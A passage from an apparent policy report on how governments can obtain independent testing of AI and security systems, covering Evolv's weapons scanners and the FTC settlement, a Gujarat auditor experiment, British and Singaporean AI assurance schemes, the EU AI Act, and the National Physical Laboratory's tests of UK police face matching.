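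The claim "detects 90% of weapons" also omits the false positive rate. At the 50% false positive rate that the FTC reported, the stadium would have to search about 5,000 people. Without a scanner, guards could also find about 90% of the weapons by thoroughly searching nine in ten visitors, chosen at random. Higher sensitivity catches more knives but also flags more water bottles, so a vendor could quote its detection rate from one setting and its false positive rate from another. A buyer needs both rates from the same setting, reported separately for guns and knives, and measured on people carrying what its own visitors carry.

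### The New York subway pilot

New York's mayor, Eric Adams, had promoted Evolv's scanners since taking office in 2022. In the summer of 2024, the police tried them at 20 subway stations for 30 days. In 2,749 scans, they found 12 knives and no guns (City & State, 2024). There were 118 false positives, or 4.3% of scans, which is close to the rate in the invented stadium example. If each knife set off one alarm, about 9% of the alarms were correct.

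Adams called the programme "very impressive" in late August, before the city had published any figures. The Legal Aid Society, which had opposed the scanners, later called it "objectively a failure". The figures don't settle the matter, because even a perfect scanner would find no guns if no rider carried one. Even if about one rider in 900 carried a gun that the scanner would detect, 2,749 scans could plausibly have found none, by the rule of three. People with guns could also have avoided the checks. The police reported no searches of riders who set off no alarm, so nobody can tell how many weapons got through. The pilot could measure false alarms but not the share of weapons detected, as a trial with planted weapons could have done.

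The pilot could also have measured labour costs, since Evolv had promised schools savings of 70% compared with metal detectors. But the police released only four sentences about it, two months after it ended and after repeated requests from journalists. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* points out that these left out how long a screening took, how many officers were needed and how many riders refused. New York did at least try the scanners in the subway before signing a contract for them. According to ArcaMax, the police had signed none by October 2024, when the city's Department of Investigation was looking into the pilot.

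### The FTC's case

The FTC filed its complaint on November 26, 2024, after a 5–0 vote. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises its two counts. The first alleged that Express did not reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity, and that the false positive rate rose as high as 50% at settings that detected them better. The second alleged that Evolv had called NCS4 fully independent without disclosing that the company had helped design the test, worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings from its report and sponsored the luncheons.

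Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. It said that the FTC "did not challenge the core efficacy" of its products, only past marketing, and that the company had always encouraged customers to run their own tests. The first count is hard to reconcile with that statement about efficacy, but because Evolv settled, no court ruled on whether the allegations were true.

A judge signed the settlement on December 5, 2024. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), lets Evolv make claims about detection, false alarms or tests only if it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. Schools that had signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 could cancel unless they had run a pilot of at least 30 days before signing, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners after using their first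 ones for over 45 days. Presumably the FTC thought these customers had seen enough to judge for themselves. That is reasonable for false alarms, which staff notice every morning, but less so for missed weapons, as the New York pilot showed.

The order requires qualified people to conduct tests objectively, but it does not stop Evolv from choosing and paying them. Such a tester has a reason to please the vendor, which can hire someone else for its next test. The agencies that rely on the report are not the tester's customers and may never find out that the test was lenient.

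### An experiment with pollution auditors

Many industries have the same conflict of interest, and researchers have measured its effects in pollution auditing. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit to the state regulator, and they choose and pay the auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

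For the plants in the treatment group:

- the researchers assigned auditors at random
- a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit
- engineering colleges took fresh readings at a random 20% of the sites, usually within a couple of weeks, to check the auditors' figures
- in the second year, auditors whose readings had matched the checks more closely earned more

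The other plants kept hiring their own auditors and paid them an average of about $480 per audit. An honest audit of a typical textile plant cost around $800, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of these plants, but the results were not used to reward or punish anyone.

For airborne particles, auditors hired by the plants reported 93% of readings as within the legal limit and placed 73% of them just below it. The colleges found that 59% of the plants' readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant, compared with roughly 5% in the treatment group.

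Some audit firms worked for both groups at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants that weren't paying them. This makes it unlikely that the treatment group just attracted more honest auditors. The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and checking, because the treated plants got all three together. But reported pollution jumped in the second year, when auditors began to earn a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect.

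The treatment plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's. The fall was mostly in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been due to chance. A few very dirty control plants account for part of the average effect, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the most extreme readings are capped. The evidence that reporting improved is therefore stronger than the evidence that pollution fell.

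### What carries over to AI

Gujarat already had rules for auditors that seemed sensible. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their licence for false reports. Most of the false reporting disappeared only when the plants stopped choosing and paying the auditors. Certifying AI testing firms would probably do little by itself if vendors still hired them.

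Central payment could work for AI products that many agencies buy. Hundreds of schools bought the same scanner, and together they could have paid for one good test by a body Evolv had not chosen. They could also have paid a second tester to repeat a sample of the walkthroughs.

But such checks would not have fixed the problem in Columbus. Gujarat's auditors invented readings, while NCS4's evaluators apparently recorded the missed knives honestly and asked for openness. Evolv influenced the test criteria and what the public could read. An agency that relies on an outside test therefore needs a tester that the vendor does not pay, a say in what the tester measures, and the right to see all the results.

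The treated plants cut their pollution because they expected accurate reports to bring penalties. AI buyers would need a similar threat, such as being ready to withhold payment or cancel the contract. Assigning testers at random also requires many testers who can do the same work. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all able to take the same measurements.

The biggest difference is in what the tester measures. Gujarat's limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two laboratories could sample the same chimney and compare numbers. Tests of weapons scanners come fairly close to this, because an alarm either sounds or doesn't when someone carries a particular knife through. Most questions about AI safety, such as whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice too often, have no agreed unit or limit. Two honest testers could choose different questions,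 judge the answers differently and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A second test that contradicted the first therefore wouldn't show whether either tester had been lenient to please the vendor.

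## Buying independent testing: the British market and its rivals

An agency can avoid a conflict of interest like Evolv's by choosing and paying the tester itself. But an agency that can't judge an AI product may also be unable to tell which testing firms are competent. The British government has counted these firms and is trying to make the good ones easier to recognise.

### Who sells assurance in Britain

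British officials use "AI assurance" to mean checking whether an AI system is trustworthy and telling others the result. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) estimated in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) that 524 firms in the UK sold it, employing about 12,600 people and generating £1.01 billion in gross value added. Their revenue was higher, because gross value added excludes what firms spend on goods and services from others.

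Only 84 of the 524 firms specialised in assurance. Most were small, and together the 84 contributed about £0.36 billion of the total. The largest group, 225 firms, developed AI themselves. DSIT suggests that developers do well in this market because they can see how models are made, while outsiders often can't. But developers also have AI to sell, and people in DSIT's focus groups said they would not trust assurance that came only from profit-seeking developers.

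An agency that wants a test has fewer firms to choose from than the total, because the count includes firms that sell advice, training and help with procedures. DSIT did not say how many run technical tests. It found that nobody was systematically checking whether the services worked. Some customers may not know what to ask for. In a survey of 1,347 business leaders, 94% were familiar with performance testing but only 35% with red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

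Assurance is therefore something of a credence good itself. A customer who can't tell whether a chatbot is accurate will also struggle to tell whether a report on it is right. A careful testing firm may then lose business to a cheaper one that does less, as in Akerlof's market for used cars.

### Why Britain began with professional standards

DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) weighed three ways to raise the quality of the market:

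- certifying or registering individual testers
- certifying the procedures they use, such as a bias audit
- accrediting whole firms, through the national accreditation body UKAS, as competent and impartial

DSIT chose to start with individuals rather than firms or procedures. To accredit a firm, UKAS needs a standard to assess it against, and DSIT found few suitable ones. Assurance firms also tailor their work to each client, which makes general requirements hard to write. Certifying procedures too early could suggest that experts agree on the methods when they do not, and could discourage firms from improving them. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, approval took six months to a year on average, and the cost put many firms off.

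A profession can develop before experts agree on how to measure a chatbot's errors. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) explains that professionalising a field usually means training or certification, and can also include codes of conduct, membership bodies and standardised practices. DSIT thought it was too early for a regulated profession, so its plan begins with a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills testers need.

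These are good reasons for Britain to proceed in this order. But qualifications address incompetence more than pressure from clients, as Gujarat's qualified but unreliable auditors showed. A code of ethics could forbid testers to let clients edit their findings, but a voluntary code applies only to firms that choose to follow it.

Skilled testers also need access to information about the system. DSIT says this may include its requirements, inputs and outputs, the underlying algorithm, and records of how its owner monitors and updates it. Some companies withhold part of this information to protect trade secrets, and others have never kept it in a usable form. An agency that hires its own tester can have the same problem, since the vendor usually controls the system. DSIT suggests, as one remedy, a secure environment where testers can examine a system without exposing private data. Britain's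 AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have piloted this approach for AI evaluations.

In 2026 DSIT set up a consortium led by BCS, the professional body for computing. Its members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution and the Ada Lovelace Institute. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, it will run for an initial year, write the code and the skills framework, and map the information that testers need. The trade association techUK, which leads the consortium's industry group, wrote in *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step* that the field started with no agreed set of competencies, no clear career path and no professional body. British agencies looking for a tester still have no professional register to consult. DSIT also promised £11 million for new assurance methods, through a fund that the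 OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) listed as active in July.

### What Singapore learned from 17 tests

Singapore began by running tests. In early 2025 the AI Verify Foundation (2025), a non-profit subsidiary of the government's digital regulator, brought in 16 specialist firms to test applications from 17 organisations that used generative AI, though one firm only gave advice. These included a health assistant for the public, a chatbot at Changi Airport and a tool that summarises medical reports at Changi General Hospital. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already in use, though some only with selected users.

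The testers had to examine the finished application, not just the language model inside it. Most of the organisations worried about inaccurate or incomplete answers, and many also worried about harmful content or breaking their industry's rules. Few could use a standard benchmark for accuracy, because no public set of questions covers a company's internal documents.

The hospital's test shows how much a tester can learn by checking an application's intermediate steps. The tool reads a patient's reports, picks out key facts and recommends follow-up based on medical guidelines. The obvious test is to compare its final output with a doctor's answer. Softserve, the testing firm, also compared the facts the tool had picked out with a correct list, and ran the extracted facts through the guideline's decision tree to find the correct recommendation. If a recommendation was wrong, the hospital could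 tell whether the tool had misread the report or misapplied the guideline.

Finding test data was the most common difficulty, and 13 of the 17 projects reported it. Even the hospital, which had historical records, needed experts to relabel some of them before a computer could mark the answers. Five projects had trouble with confidentiality or security rules, and another five with slow or limited connections to the application. In three, the application gave different answers to the same question, so the testers struggled to get repeatable results.

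Choosing a measure also took expert judgement. A "faithfulness" score, for instance, can record whether the source documents support an answer or only whether they don't contradict it. If a chatbot invents a fee that the documents don't mention, the answer fails the first version but passes the second. An agency comparing two testers' faithfulness scores would need to know which version each used. In 14 of the projects, another language model marked at least some of the answers. This is cheap and fast, but people have to check a sample of the marks. Thirteen projects used human reviewers.

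Many of the tests took only 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. Most used a few hundred test cases, which is too few to rule out rare failures.

In a guest article in the foundation's report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI, one of the testers, estimated that catching a 0.01% failure "with 99.99% confidence" takes about 10,000 prompts. It would take about 92,000. With 10,000 independent prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. The article's wider point, that blind testing for rare failures is impractical, still holds, but a buyer who relied on the 10,000 figure would order a test about a ninth of the necessary size.

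The foundation did not ask to see the test results, which may have made companies more willing to take part. The pilot shows that outside testers can examine real applications in a few weeks, but not how many applications did badly or whether a second tester would have reached the same verdict.

By May 2026 a follow-on programme in Singapore had supported tests of 30 applications, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026*. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reports that the government announced a scheme that month to accredit testing firms, an option Britain had postponed. The AI Verify Foundation has now accredited a first group. Because there are few standards, the foundation approves each firm only for specific testing services, which it checks against guidelines such as the government's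 starter kit for testing language-model applications.

Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns buyers that it does not guarantee a tested system is safe, and that a test does not cover later updates or differences in how a buyer deploys the system. The published criteria cover technical competence, finances and track record, but not who chooses or pays the tester. An agency can use the list of accredited firms to avoid incompetent ones, but it still has to arrange the test so that the firm answers to it.

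### Three products sold as assurance

An agency that asks for "assurance" may get one of three different things. The first is a certificate for a company's management, usually under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (Singapore Accreditation Council, 2025) explains that the standard sets requirements for how an organisation establishes, runs and keeps improving its system for managing AI. A certifier checks whether the company has suitable procedures and follows them. In Britain, UKAS (2025) has been running a pilot to accredit the certifiers. Neither certification nor accreditation measures how often a particular product is wrong.

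The second product is a document review, in which an assessor reads the vendor's design records and test reports and may interview staff. This can reveal that nobody tested the system on the right people, or that the vendor's conclusions go beyond its data. But the assessor still relies on results that someone else produced. Only the third product, a test of the system itself, gives the buyer new results.

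Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tried to combine all three kinds of evidence. Their assessor identifies the people involved, from the leaders who ordered the system to those it affects, and interviews them about each stage of the system's life. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documents, then uses a scoring grid to rate each aspect of the project twice, once for the team's process and once for its results, on four levels from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The final report gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest means that the assessor did not get enough access to judge the system, so a vendor can't get a better grade by withholding evidence.

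The researchers tried the method on two systems. One was a tool for labelling business documents that a large private firm had built and already retired. They interviewed four employees and learned that the firm had built it partly because its leaders wanted to show they were doing something with AI. The firm had hardly involved the intended users at the start, and one designer described the work as "building something that no one was asking for".

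The other was a tool to help allocate housing assistance, which a public agency was testing. The researchers interviewed seven people, three of them users. One user wanted to know how the tool affected people seeking housing but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the project, and people struggled to answer questions about earlier stages.

These are useful discoveries, and an assessor who had talked to the document tool's users at the start might have saved the firm the cost of building it. But the researchers did not collect either system's data, documents or performance results, so they could try out the interviews but not the part of the method that judges results. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the housing tool puts the right families first. To find out, the agency would need past applications with known outcomes, a decision about which mistakes matter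 most, and a comparison with its existing way of allocating help. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not show whether the tool chooses the right families either, though a well-managed agency is more likely to have considered the question.

The researchers also interviewed six specialists in assurance, auditing or governance, most of whom thought the method was sound. But a lawyer at a large car company could not imagine any organisation they had worked with "subjecting themselves to third-party assurance", because internal teams know the business and its systems better. The researchers conclude that companies currently have too little incentive to pay for third-party assurance.

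### How the EU AI Act creates demand

A law can supply the incentive. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires "high-risk" AI to undergo a conformity assessment, in which the maker or an approved outside body formally checks that the product meets legal or technical requirements. In 2024 DSIT cited a study by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of British regulators, which suggested that more British customers seeking assurance were looking to foreign laws, such as the Act and New York's law on bias audits in hiring.

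The Act requires less outside testing than this may suggest. For most high-risk uses, including hiring, exam marking and decisions on public benefits, the provider does its own assessment. It checks its quality management and technical documents against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration and puts a CE mark on the system. A government that buys such a system gets something close to an attestation, although the provider can face legal penalties if it is false.

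The rules for biometric systems, such as face recognition, are stricter. Their makers can assess themselves only if they have fully applied officially recognised European standards or equivalent EU specifications. Otherwise they need an outside assessor (a "notified body"). If the system is for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, a government market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. AI in products such as medical devices follows those products' existing procedures, which often involve an outside body. Even a notified body for biometric systems starts by reviewing the maker's management and documents, though it must run its own tests if the maker's do not satisfy it.

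Public bodies that use high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs. They must also register their use in an EU database, and they may not use a system that its provider has not registered. Before first use, they must usually write a fundamental rights impact assessment, which describes who the system will affect, what harm it could do and what they will do if something goes wrong. An agency can meet most of these duties by relying on the accuracy figures in the provider's instructions, without measuring accuracy on its own cases.

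None of this applies yet. The main duties for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in amendments that took effect on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as biometrics, employment, law enforcement and border control, and from August 2, 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. The official reason for the delay, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, is that the necessary standards and guidance should be ready first. That is sensible, since makers can hardly prove that they meet requirements that haven't been specified. But testing firms will wait longer for the customers they were going to gain from the law, and once the standards exist, more makers of biometric systems will be able to assess themselves.

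The Act also excludes AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same image-recognition software to a border agency and an army would have to assess it for the border agency. The army could ask for the assessment documents, but the Act gives it no right to them, and they would describe how the software performs at a border crossing.

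### The Pentagon's 79 testing vendors

An armed force that wants outside tests therefore has to buy them on its own initiative. To try to make this easy, the US Defense Department invited companies in February 2021 to bid for AI testing work, under agreements with a total ceiling of more than $249 million. Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* reported that officials wanted to connect military offices with companies that could help them bring AI into use. They hoped the rest of the government would use the agreements too.

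A year later the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Pentagon's central AI office, announced agreements with 79 vendors, 44 of them small businesses. Each agreement allowed orders of up to $15 million, but if the overall ceiling from 2021 still applied, the average would have been only about $3.2 million per vendor.

These were blanket purchase agreements, which settle terms in advance so that an office can order quickly, but do not oblige anyone to order anything. The number of vendors and the ceiling therefore do not show how much testing took place. The Pentagon merged JAIC into a new digital and AI office later in 2022. Little public information is available about which systems the vendors tested, what they found or whether any commander acted on the findings.

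The agreements meant that a military office no longer had to run a full competition to find a tester. It still needed money for the test, permission to share data, and someone who could say what the system had to do and how well. With 79 vendors to choose from, it also needed someone who could compare their proposals.

### The Nimrod and the "intelligent customer"

A ministry can hire a capable contractor, pay a second company to check the work, and still fail to learn that a system is dangerous. This happened to Britain's Ministry of Defence with the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft. On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry, the Nimrod Review, which reported in 2009. His *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) attributes the fire to leaking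 fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. BAE Systems, the contractor, responded to the review by saying that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, a document that sets out the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. BAE Systems wrote it with the ministry's project team, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review*, in extracts published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", and the fire hazard around the hot pipe was among them. The review found that QinetiQ had supported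 signing off the work without having read BAE's reports.

The ministry's own team could have caught this. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230* found that the team had let a relatively junior person manage the safety case without adequate supervision, and had not read BAE's reports carefully. It had failed to act as an "intelligent customer", meaning a buyer that knows enough to specify the work, question the supplier and judge the result. The review also said the ministry had "outsourced its thinking", according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

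BAE and QinetiQ had far more relevant experience than most AI testing firms have today, and aircraft engineers had established methods for analysing hazards. Better professional standards might have made the two companies more careful, but the ministry would still have needed someone to read what they delivered. A reader with no engineering training could have seen from the list that many hazards were still open and asked why the work was being called complete. Deciding which of those hazards could bring down an aircraft required engineers who answered to the ministry and had time to study the reports.

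## A public laboratory tests a system already in use: British police facial recognition

Some governments have public laboratories that can test AI without relying on vendor funding. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the face-matching software that police forces across the UK use to identify suspects. It found that the software produced false matches far more often for some groups than for others. Police chiefs changed a setting in response, then reversed the change a month later.

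The software searches the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs, taken when police detained people. An officer uploads a "probe" image, such as a still from a CCTV or doorbell camera, and the software looks for the same face among the custody photographs. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, bought the algorithm from the company Cognitec. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test says that face search was added to the database in 2013 and upgraded in 2021. Police run around 25,000 searches a month.

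### How the match threshold works

The software scores every photograph in the database for its similarity to the probe, then lists the highest-scoring ones. The buyer can set a match threshold, which is the score a photograph must exceed to be listed. Without a threshold, every search returns some faces, even if police have never detained the person they are looking for. A high threshold removes most of the wrong faces, but it also removes some right ones, because a poor picture of the right person can score low.

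The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured this trade-off. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, who came from acting and extras agencies and the police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 real custody images. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photograph was in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose photograph was not. Converted to searches per 1,000, the results were:

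| Threshold | Right person found, if in the database | False match, if not in the database | False match, white women | False match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 919 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 27 | 1 | 99 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 131 | 32 | 385 |
| 0.70 | 998 | 326 | 149 | 716 |

Suppose police search for 2,000 people, half of whom are in the database. At a threshold of 0.80, the software finds 990 of the 1,000 people in the database and returns at least one wrong face in 27 of the other 1,000 searches. If police lower the threshold to 0.75, they find five more of the right people, but 104 more searches return a false match. If they raise it from 0.80 to 0.85, they miss 16 more of the right people, but 25 fewer searches return a false match. As with weapons scanners, the share of matches that are right also depends on the base rate, which here is the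 share of wanted people who are in the database.

The false positive rate varied widely between groups. At a threshold of 0.80, it was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Almost all the false matches for Black people involved women. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. People under 42 also had more false matches than older people. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software missed more of the people it should have found. It found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones.

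A false match harms the person wrongly matched to the probe image, who may become a suspect because their custody photograph looks similar. This person is usually of the same ethnicity and sex as the person in the probe image. The laboratory estimated the ethnicity and sex of the people who would be falsely matched if probe images followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. Black women make up about 1% of those arrests but would be 9% of the top-ranked false matches at a threshold of 0.70. White men make up 69% of the arrests but would be 29% of those false matches.

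### How far the figures apply to police searches

Press reports said the software gave false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. That ratio is imprecise, because the rate for white women at the 0.80 threshold seems to come from a single false match in about 800 searches. The gap is not in doubt, though, since the laboratory's margin of error puts the rate for Black women between about 5% and 15%.

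The police database has about 100 times as many photographs as the test database, so each search has many more chances to find a lookalike. False matches are therefore probably more common in real use at the same threshold. But the laboratory used equal numbers of Asian, Black and white faces, while the police database probably holds mostly white ones. White suspects would then have more lookalikes than in the test, and the gap in false matches between groups could be smaller.

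The test photographs were also much better than most CCTV stills. They were in focus, showed the whole face and had about 200 pixels between the eyes. The laboratory noted that police might have to adjust the threshold for images of different quality.

### What officials knew and when

The Home Office had signs of bias well before the laboratory's test. Its own tests in 2022, the year after the upgrade, found that the new algorithm returned seven times as many correct matches as the old one. They also showed more false positives for women than for men, and differences between ethnic groups. Wilding and Boffey report this in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian that drew on internal police documents.

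The Home Office commissioned the laboratory in winter 2023, as part of a plan to increase face searches significantly. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold for matches, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

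The forces had reason to complain, since a suspect the software misses may go on to hurt someone else. But the fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many of the lost matches were correct. On the laboratory's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 loses only about 8% of the correct matches. If the same was true of police images, most of the lost leads were false. If police images are much worse, the higher threshold may have hidden many correct matches, as the forces believed, and the laboratory's figures are a weaker guide to real searches. The council could have found out by following up a sample of the earlier matches. Wilding and Boffey report the forces' complaints but no such follow-up.

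Police then ran roughly 300,000 more searches before the public heard about the problem. In spring 2025 the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" face searches and to check images against the database before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025). The Home Office published the laboratory's report on December 4, 2025, and the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had heard about the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing because the regulator was in regular contact with the Home Office and police, and asked for "urgent clarity". The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, said that police had been using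 the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

The Home Office said the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its search results "in a limited set of circumstances". Neither the Home Office nor the police chiefs would disclose the current threshold. But the Home Office wrote that, at the setting police use, the algorithm finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the algorithm reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups were large.

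### Human review and the new algorithm

The Home Office's main defence is that the software makes no decisions. Police must treat a match as intelligence, not evidence. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer checks the match again, and both look for other evidence before anyone acts. If this works, a false match takes up a few minutes of police time and the wrongly matched person never hears of it. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people police questioned by mistake.

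The laboratory did not test the human reviewers, so its report can't show how many false matches they catch. False matches can be hard to spot because the software picks the most similar faces out of millions, and a wrong one may look very much like the person in the probe image.

The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine these safeguards, and the inspectorate reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, says that some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action. Some users had uploaded blurred images or images with several faces. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), from a company that sells face comparison software, adds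 that police did not always record their searches. These gaps in the records make the absence of reported wrongful arrests less reassuring. CaraComp also cites the inspectorate's count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match.

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from the company Idemia, described in a second Home Office *Summary* (2025). The department chose it in an open competition, partly on results from its own test environment. The laboratory then tested it before police used it, which is a better order than the department followed with Cognitec. The inspectors still found that the algorithm was more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly. The Home Office planned an operational test for early 2026 and expected the algorithm to go live that year, but it is unclear whether it has.

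The department says police can use the new algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". At a threshold of 0.85, the old algorithm also showed no statistically significant differences between groups in false matches. Demographic variation in practice therefore depends largely on which threshold the police choose for the new system, and whether they keep it if the number of leads falls. They can't carry over the old threshold, because a score of 0.80 from one company's algorithm does not mean the same as 0.80 from another's.

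### What a good rank in the US tests can tell a buyer

Police forces without a laboratory can consult the public face recognition tests of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them all on the same large collections of photographs, which the developers cannot see, and publishes the error rates. Buyers get a free, independent comparison of many vendors, based on far more faces than they could collect and label themselves. Since late 2019, NIST has also reported how errors differ between demographic groups. A force can use the results to rule out weak algorithms before it contacts vendors.

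London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police knew from NIST's tests that the NEC algorithm they used performed well. *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) explains that they still had the National Physical Laboratory test it to find out how it performed under police operating conditions.

A rank applies only to the version of the software that was tested. Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020, and the Police National Database was still using it in late 2025, when the company had reached version 5.9. NIST's tests had recorded improvements in the meantime, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. A buyer who looked up Cognitec's latest results would have seen scores for a better product than the one the police had.

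Results also depend on the quality of local photographs. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* describes a review in which Scotland's biometrics commissioner and police inspectorate found that a "sizeable portion" of the custody images police took between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for face recognition. Even a top-ranked algorithm would help little with those images.

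A highly ranked system can also have very different error rates for different groups. According to a Federation of American Scientists article cited by CaraComp, the system that performed best as of March 2025 had a false positive rate 358 times as high among West African women older than 65 as among Eastern European men between 35 and 50. A buyer has to look up the error rates for the people in its own database, at a threshold close to the one it will use.

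### Who decides which errors are acceptable

The National Physical Laboratory could tell the police what error rates to expect at each threshold, but not which rates were acceptable. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 added about 21 false matches for each extra suspect found. Checking 21 more people might be reasonable in a murder investigation, provided detectives do check them, but it would be hard to justify for shoplifting. Police could set different thresholds for different crimes, but someone would still have to decide how much more often an innocent Black woman may come up as a possible suspect than an innocent white woman. More test data would not settle that legal and political question.

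The laboratory also could not make anyone act on its results. The Home Office commissioned the work and decided when to publish it, and the police chiefs chose the threshold. The ICO can order an organisation to stop using personal data unlawfully, but it could not act on findings nobody had shown it. In 2026 it audited five forces' use of face recognition and made 107 recommendations, including checks on accuracy and bias. The forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

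The inspectors also found that no comprehensive law governs the technology. The government announced plans for one in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), published that November. The law would create an independent body with powers to monitor police forces and enforce standards. To use those powers in a case like this one, the body would need to see test results when the police do and have a standard to enforce, such as a maximum false positive rate for any group.

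## How the US military tests AI, and where its capacity falls short

The US Defense Department has far more evaluation capacity than a city or a police force. The Army, Navy and Air Force run their own test organisations, with professional testers and ranges where they can fly, fire and jam equipment. Above them is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, known as DOT&E, which assesses major weapons and reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. ("Test and evaluation" is the military term for measuring a system's performance and judging what the results mean for its use.)

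Congress created the Pentagon's weapons-testing office in 1983 after scandals that included M16 rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam and test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Vendors do not pay the testing office, whereas Evolv paid the centre that tested its scanner. The law also requires the office to report its findings to Congress, while Britain's National Physical Laboratory had to wait for the Home Office to publish its report on face matching.

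But Congress designed the office for expensive weapons that change slowly. AI software changes often and can be cheap, and some of it reaches troops through purchasing routes the office hardly sees. In 2025 the department also cut about three quarters of the office's civilian posts.

### From requirement to fielding

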